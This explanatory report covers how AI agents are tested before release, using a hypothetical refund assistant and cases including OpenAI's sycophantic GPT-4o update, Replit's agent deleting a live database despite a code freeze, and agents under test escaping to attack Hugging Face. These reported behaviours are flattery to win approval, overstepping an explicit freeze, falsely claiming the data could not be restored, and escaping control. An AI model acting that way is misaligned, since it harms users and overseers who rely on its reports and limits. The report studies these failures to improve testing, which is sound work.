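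These were mostly young companies, and four were still trying out a concept, so the figures probably make established firms look worse than they are. Lu and colleagues also offer a method for building tests, which gives them a reason to stress the need for one. Still, the result fits what the interviewed teams reported. It matters most for updates, because a company that cannot tell whether a new version is better than the old one has no basis for switching.

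Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports a global survey in which 74% of enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deploying it. This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of how well they tested. One company may withdraw an agent within an hour because its monitoring works well, and another after months of complaints.

### What the test code covers

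In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the tests in 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went into tools and workflows, which behave like ordinary software. Less than 5% went into the part that depends on the model, and prompts, the written instructions to the model, appeared in about 1% of tests.

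The study counted only unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single pieces of code. It would miss a team that tested its prompts in other ways, such as by trying them by hand. But teams rarely repeat manual trials after every edit. If a developer at the retailer rewords the refund instructions on a Friday afternoon, only an automatic test is likely to check the change before Monday.

Developers test security more often than prompts, but they rarely test it against deliberate attacks. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. They found conventional tests in 137 projects (87%) and tests of security or safety limits in 95 (61%), such as whether a browser agent refuses to open a forbidden website. Only eight projects (5%) had tests that used prompt injection or similar attacks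 to try to get the agent past its limits.

In 152 of the projects, the agent also had several ways to do similar things, so a control on one might not cover another. The retailer would create the same gap if it gave the assistant a second tool for issuing store credit and forgot to apply the $100 limit to it. Dai and colleagues recorded only whether controls and tests were present, not whether they worked.

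Huo and colleagues also found few tests of recovery from errors. Yet some of the untested code would be easy to test because it is ordinary software. When the model writes a command to refund $64, for example, ordinary code reads the amount, checks it and calls the payment system. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how well the test suites of ten popular agents cover the code that depends on the model's output. On average, the tests executed 44% of that code's lines and caught 34% of the small faults that the researchers planted. The share of lines executed ranged from 5% in RD-Agent, a research agent, to 93% in Kimi Code, a coding agent.

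The ten agents' code seems thinly tested overall, although the paper presents the part that handles the model's output as specially neglected. By the paper's own figures, tests executed 49% of the lines and 37% of the branches across all the code, compared with 44% and 41% in the part that handles the model's output.

Xiong and colleagues then built a program that writes tests for such code. It found 122 bugs in the agents, 69 of which the developers have confirmed. However, it detected only 43 of 250 past bugs from the projects, so these tests would supplement other methods rather than replace them.

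Commercial products may have better tests than open-source ones, but many are built on the same frameworks. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 61% of respondents with a deployed agent used an existing framework. Before the retailer adopts such an agent, a developer could spend an hour looking through its public tests for one in which a tool fails halfway or an email contains hidden instructions.

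### The ChatGPT update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the update passed its tests.

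OpenAI had tested the update in four ways:

- Standard test sets measured its skill at mathematics, coding and conversation, as well as its personality.
- Safety tests looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length.
- A small number of users received it in an A/B test.

The model generally did well on the test sets, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

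The A/B test had a weakness that adding more users would not have fixed. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers, and the A/B test counted the same ratings. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, regardless of what it says to get it. The retailer would repeat the mistake if it reworded the assistant's instructions to raise customer satisfaction and then judged the result by customer satisfaction, because an assistant that paid every claim would score best.

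A metamorphic test could have exposed the fault without anyone having to define the perfect answer. The tester describes a bad plan, such as putting all one's savings into a risky business, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's. The model's assessment of the plan should be the same both times. If the new version praises the user's own plans much more often than the old version did, the update has made the model more sycophantic. Testers could also have replayed old conversations and graded the replies for flattery. Neither suggestion depends on hindsight, because staff already knew of the risk.

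A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, since OpenAI went from the first users to all of them in about a day and recognised the problem two days later. But the benefit would have been limited, because the A/B test was already a small first stage and it measured the wrong thing.

The testers' doubts are harder to learn from because OpenAI does not report how often its experts had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how reliable those doubts are. The useful response to a vague doubt is to ask for the conversations that caused it and turn them into test cases. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night, began a full rollback on the Monday, and has since added sycophancy tests to its process.

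### The trial that ran on live data

Three months later, an agent deleted a company's live database. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent more than 100 hours building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes the software that users describe. According to SaaStr, the deleted database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

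Lemkin tried things out in a preview version of the app that used the same database as the live version, so every experiment ran on real data, even though it looked like a test. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the platform did not enforce it.

The agent then claimed that nobody could restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it. If Lemkin had believed the false claim, it could have done as much damage as the deletion.

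SaaStr does not describe which tests Replit had run on the agent beforehand, so we can't tell whether a test missed the problem or nobody tested for it. Three simple checks would have revealed the danger. A user can add an invented customer in the preview and look for that customer in the live app. Replit's developers could have given the agent a copy of a database, told it to change nothing, made its queries come back empty (as they reportedly did for Lemkin) and compared the records before and after. Anyone who depends on a backup can restore it once before they need it, which is more reliable than asking the agent whether it can be restored.

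The first of these matters most. It tests the environment rather than the agent, so the result would have been the same however well the agent behaved. Fortune quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Within days the company announced separate databases for development and live use, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

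Users still have to check their own set-up. Replit now warns in its documentation that an app may use a database connection its owner has added by hand instead of the built-in one, so a developer who adds the address of a live database could recreate the original problem. SaaStr also doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze, since users have to choose it.

### Three small changes to Claude Code

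The 2026 case shows that a company with extensive tests can still release a worse product. In March and April, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. One altered how much reasoning the agent did by default. Another introduced a fault in caching, which stores earlier work for reuse, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. The third, on 16 April, was an instruction to be less wordy. Combined with other changes to the instructions, it made the agent's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

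Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but the reports were at first hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. Each change affected different users at different times, so the decline looked random. Neither staff use of the product nor the company's evaluations initially reproduced the decline.

InfoQ (2026) gives three reasons why these failures passed the tests. Staff were using different versions from customers. The caching fault appeared only in stale sessions, which a user had left and come back to. The evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the changed instructions.

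The first reason is that the tested version differed from the public one, a mistake any company could make. If the retailer's clerks try the assistant on an internal version with a newer model, their good experience is little evidence that the version answering customers works well. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public builds.

Stale sessions are a harder problem because good testing practice helps to hide them. A mock shop that resets before every run gives clean, comparable results, but every conversation in it is fresh. A real customer may write on Monday, look for the receipt and reply on Thursday. To catch faults in such conversations, the retailer needs some runs in which it saves a half-finished conversation, lets the stored data expire and then continues. Few testers would have thought of this before the incident, so the retailer was arguably unlucky to miss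 the fault.

A 3% drop is also hard to detect. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs and a change lowers this to 77%. If testers run each version 300 times, they will be able to distinguish the difference from chance in only about one in seven comparisons. To detect it four times out of five, they need about 2,900 runs of each version. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces this number somewhat, but a team that tests every edit on 50 cases will still miss many declines of this size. Several small declines can add up to one that customers notice.

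A staged rollout with a control group would have given Anthropic the best chance of catching all three changes. If a random 5% of users had kept the old configuration, Anthropic could have compared their results with everyone else's instead of having to judge whether complaints were unusually frequent. It now plans gradual rollouts, waiting periods before a change spreads, broader evaluations for every change to the instructions, and better records of which version was in use.

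Customers can collect evidence too. InfoQ also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The retailer will have similar logs of its rented model's work. If it compares them each month, it doesn't have to wait for the supplier to confirm that something has changed.

### Why these cases say little about how often tests fail

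All three failures became known because users noticed them and complained publicly. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes similar failures in 2026 at other large companies, which withdrew features within days of launch. An assistant that wrongly refuses one honest claim in 100 would probably never appear in such an article, because each customer sees one refusal and only the retailer could see the pattern.

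Successful tests are even less visible, because a company has no incident to explain when a red team finds a flaw and a developer repairs it. One of the few public examples is from September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

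Published cases can show how a failure got past the tests, but not which company tests well or which practice catches the most faults. The public may hear about only some of the faults that tests miss and none of those they catch. A company that catches 95 of 100 faults and one that catches five could therefore each have one publicly known failure.

The retailer can answer the last question for itself by keeping a list of every fault it finds in the assistant, before and after rollout. Each entry needs the date, the damage, the practice that found the fault and the earlier tests that should have found it. If half of the faults that reach customers involve conversations that paused for several days, the retailer can write a test for such conversations next.

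## How are test results turned into a decision to release?

To judge from test results whether the refund assistant is good enough to launch, somebody has to decide how many mistakes of each kind the retailer can tolerate. They should do so before the final tests, because a manager who sees the results first, with the Christmas sales approaching, may conclude that whatever the assistant scored is acceptable.

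### Criteria for the refund assistant

The retailer should base its criteria on what each mistake would cost, not on what the assistant has managed so far. For a shop with 1,000 requests on an ordinary day and 2,000 after Christmas, they might look like this:

| Criterion | Test | Condition for release | Blocking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds the shop does not owe | 6,000 past emails, one run each | None | Yes |
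| Payments without an identity check, above $100 or twice for one claim | Commands sent straight to the payment system | The system rejects every one | Yes |
| One customer's details sent to another | Every run, including the red team's saved attacks | None | Yes |
| Stop switch | A drill | All payments stop within five minutes | Yes |
| Equal treatment | Every group of customers with at least 300 of the 6,000 emails | Error rate at most 2 percentage points above the clerks' | Yes |
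| Right decisions overall | The same 6,000 emails | At least as many as the clerks | No |
| Consistency | 100 emails in four wordings, four tries each | 90 emails handled correctly all 16 times | No |
| Cases passed to a clerk | The same 6,000 emails | At most 25% | No |

Failing a blocking criterion stops the release, regardless of the average score. If the assistant fails any other criterion, the person in charge may still approve the launch but has to explain why in writing. The retailer needs the limit on cases passed to a clerk because, without it, an assistant could avoid mistakes by handing over every case.

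Requiring no wrongful refunds in 6,000 emails is stricter than it looks. Passing would put the true rate below about 0.05%, but an assistant with a true rate of 0.01% would still fail 45% of the time. If the retailer finds this too harsh, it can use about 9,500 emails and allow one wrongful refund, as long as it decides this before the test begins.

Reviewers compare the assistant with the clerks because clerks make mistakes too. They judge both sets of decisions against the refund policy without knowing who made which. If the assistant were replacing an older program, they would compare it with that program instead. Even with equal error rates, the risks differ, because a clerk who misunderstands a new rule mishandles only their own cases, while the assistant would mishandle every case under that rule until somebody noticed.

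### A good average that still blocks the release

Suppose the assistant pays no wrongful refunds, and all its mistakes on the 6,000 emails are wrongful refusals or refunds that are too small:

| Emails | Number | Assistant's wrong decisions | Clerks' wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With many spelling mistakes | 600 | 72 (12.0%) | 30 (5.0%) |
| All others | 5,400 | 81 (1.5%) | 162 (3.0%) |
| Total | 6,000 | 153 (2.55%) | 192 (3.2%) |

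The assistant makes a fifth fewer mistakes than the clerks overall. But customers who misspell many words get a wrong decision from the assistant 7 percentage points more often than from the clerks. The release criterion allows a gap of at most 2 points, so the release does not go ahead.

On a day with 2,000 requests, the assistant would make 51 wrong decisions and the clerks would make 64, so each such day that the release is blocked results in 13 more wrong decisions. The retailer set the rule anyway because it did not want to improve service for most customers by making it worse for those who write badly, for whom wrong decisions would rise from 10 a day to 24.

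A narrower release would be better than either choice. An ordinary spell-checker could send emails with many spelling mistakes to the clerks and leave the rest to the assistant. This would reduce the total to 37 wrong decisions a day. The retailer would have to test this arrangement too, because the spell-checker may sort some emails wrongly and the tenth of the mail it sends straight to clerks counts towards the 25% limit.

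### Who accepts the remaining risk?

Even the narrower release would give nearly 2% of customers a wrong decision. One named person, who must have the authority to say no, should decide whether to accept that on the retailer's behalf. The head of customer service is a better choice than the head of the project, who has promised a launch date.

The person responsible for the release decision signs a short note that identifies the tested version and lists its known faults and anything left untested, such as photographs. The note should expire, perhaps after six months, so that the retailer has to review the evidence again. If anybody changed a criterion after seeing the results, the note should include the old figure and the reason for the change. Without such a note, a committee can approve a launch that none of its members would have approved alone.

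### Which changes call for a new test?

The signature covers only the configuration the testers used. A program can calculate a short code from the live assistant's instructions, tool settings and model version, and block it from starting if the code differs from that of the tested configuration. This check would catch the mistake that contributed to Claude Code's decline, when staff and customers were using different versions. It won't catch a supplier's change to a rented model if the version name stays the same, so the retailer still needs its scheduled regression tests.

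| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Any part of the behaviour may change | Everything, including the red team's attacks |
| Reworded instructions | Cases unrelated to the edit may get worse | The blocking criteria and the 6,000 emails |
| New tool, such as one for store credit | The assistant may get a way around the $100 limit | The tool's own limits, then whole conversations |
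| Higher refund limit | The same mistake costs more, and fraud pays better | The red team's attacks, with stricter thresholds |
| New customers, such as businesses | The old emails no longer represent the mail | A fresh sample from the new group |
| Fewer clerks checking the work | Mistakes that clerks used to catch reach customers | The remaining clerks, using deliberately wrong proposals |

A fix for a data leak can't wait for two weeks of testing, so the retailer can turn off the affected tool at once, run the blocking tests on the fixed version, and finish the other tests before turning the tool back on for everyone.

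### Rollout, stopping rules and rollback

The decision to release should include the stages of the rollout and the conditions for ending it. On ordinary days, with 1,000 requests, the stages might be:

| Share of customers | Length | Requests handled | Failure rates ruled out if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 days | 280 | Above about 1.1% |
| 10% | 28 days | 2,800 | Above about 0.11% |
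| 50% | 28 days | 14,000 | Above about 0.02% |

The first stage is too small to reveal a rare fault, but it shows how customers respond to the assistant's replies. The three stages take ten weeks, so a retailer that wants the assistant fully in use before Christmas has to start by mid-October.

Some events should stop the assistant the first time they happen, such as a payment to a stranger or a leaked phone number. Ordinary mistakes need a numerical rule, because a few will occur every day. From the second stage on, clerks could review 50 randomly chosen cases each evening and stop the assistant if six or more are wrong. If the assistant's error rate matches the clerks' 3.2%, this rule will give a false alarm about once in 200 evenings. If a fault raises the rate to 12%, the rule has a 56% chance of catching it on the first evening and a 92% chance within three.

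Rollback means returning to the previous version or to the clerks. It does not recover money or unsend emails, so the retailer also needs a list of affected customers and someone to contact them. Conversations in progress have to go to a clerk with their logs.

The retailer also has to keep enough clerks to handle requests if it has to switch the assistant off. Suppose it had 20 clerks who each handled 50 requests a day, and it kept only five after the assistant took over. Without the assistant, the backlog would grow by 750 requests a day. A rehearsal before launch would reveal this shortfall and show whether the stop switch works while payments are under way.

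### Would it be better to learn from live failures?

Testing can delay a useful product, and the delay does real harm, as the 13 extra wrong decisions a day show. Testing can also create false confidence, which is a real danger, but live use can create it too, as it did in the A/B test of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

Learning from live failures does little harm when somebody notices the mistake quickly and can correct it. If the assistant sends a clumsy email or passes on a case it could have settled, the retailer loses little by finding out from customers. A leaked phone number is more serious because the leak can't be undone. Wrongful refusals are hard to detect in live use because many customers will give up without complaining.

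The retailer should therefore spend most of its pre-launch testing time on harm it could not undo or would not notice, and leave tone and convenience to the first stage of the rollout. The list of untested conditions in the signed note gives some protection against false confidence if people read it.

### What the law requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to test AI systems classed as high-risk before selling them or putting them into use. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but Article 9 does not specify who in the company has to accept it. It also gives no figures, so two suppliers of similar recruitment software could set very different thresholds.

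These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *EU AI Act Update*, by the law firm Orrick (2026), gives the new dates. The duties for uses that the Act lists as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A system on the market by then has to meet them only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unmodified. A supplier that launches in November 2027 can therefore put off the legal duty to test for years.

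FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, gives employment screening, credit scoring and education as examples of the listed uses. Answering refund requests is not among them. If the retailer also let its assistant decide which customers may pay in instalments, that use would probably count as credit scoring.

The Act has separate rules for testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions before release. *Article 60* requires the provider to submit a plan to a national authority, get its approval and register the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* adds that participants must give informed consent. Under the Act's definitions, a provider that skips these steps and calls its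 launch a pilot has put the system into service. *Article 60a*, which the Omnibus added, lets member states allow similar tests for another group of regulated products.

#### Supplier or user?

The duty to test under Article 9 falls on the provider. The European Commission gives the example of a company that develops CV-screening software, and a bank that uses the software is a "deployer". But a company that builds a tool for its own use can also be a provider. If the refund assistant were high-risk, the retailer could not leave the testing to the lab that rents out the model, because the retailer put the product together and runs it under its own name.

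According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, from 2 December 2027 some deployers must themselves assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and update the assessment if relevant conditions change. This assessment does not replace product testing, because it would not show on paper how often the system makes mistakes.

When a US government agency uses AI, federal rules make the agency responsible for testing it. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, gave agencies one year to apply minimum safeguards, including testing before use, to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model must test it another way, for example by sending it queries and checking the answers. The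 agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing. The memorandum does not bind private companies such as the retailer.

#### Medical devices

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to AI in medical devices only from 2 August 2028, but makers of these devices already need evidence of safety and performance under older laws. US law also offers a practical way to decide when a changed product needs a new test. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes together with the device.

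The maker of a program that reads kidney scans could state in its plan that it will retrain the program for new image formats, and specify how it will test each version and what accuracy the version must reach. If a version meets those conditions, the maker can release it without a new application. A new use, such as reading scans of adults instead of infants, would normally need another review. The retailer could likewise agree in advance which small edits to its assistant's instructions need only the standard tests.

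### Does the EU Act cover tests that harm outsiders?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. After agents being tested attacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026, lawyers and the European Commission disagreed about whether this exemption protects the laboratories.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises two views, reported by Euronews, on whether the EU AI Act applies during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had not foreseen models escaping. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market.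 The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading is closer to the wording of the exemption, which depends on what the company has done with the model, not on who gets hurt. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and breaking into Hugging Face was not any product's intended purpose. The exemption does exclude tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, so an escape does not count as one.

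The Commission has a better argument based on the separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that these developers must assess and reduce serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Careless testing of a model that later goes on sale in the EU could breach that duty. It is less clear that the duty covers the unreleased research model responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

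The Act may also cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that it does once staff start using the model, unless the laboratory developed and uses it solely for scientific research. Testing before staff start using the model would remain exempt. Pistillo wrote this before the incidents and calls the question open.

The exemption concerns only the AI Act, so it does not make a break-in lawful. In California, a non-profit has sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

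The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

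By mid-October the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Office's questions to leading developers include whether their models run in environments they cannot escape. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed since.

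On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.
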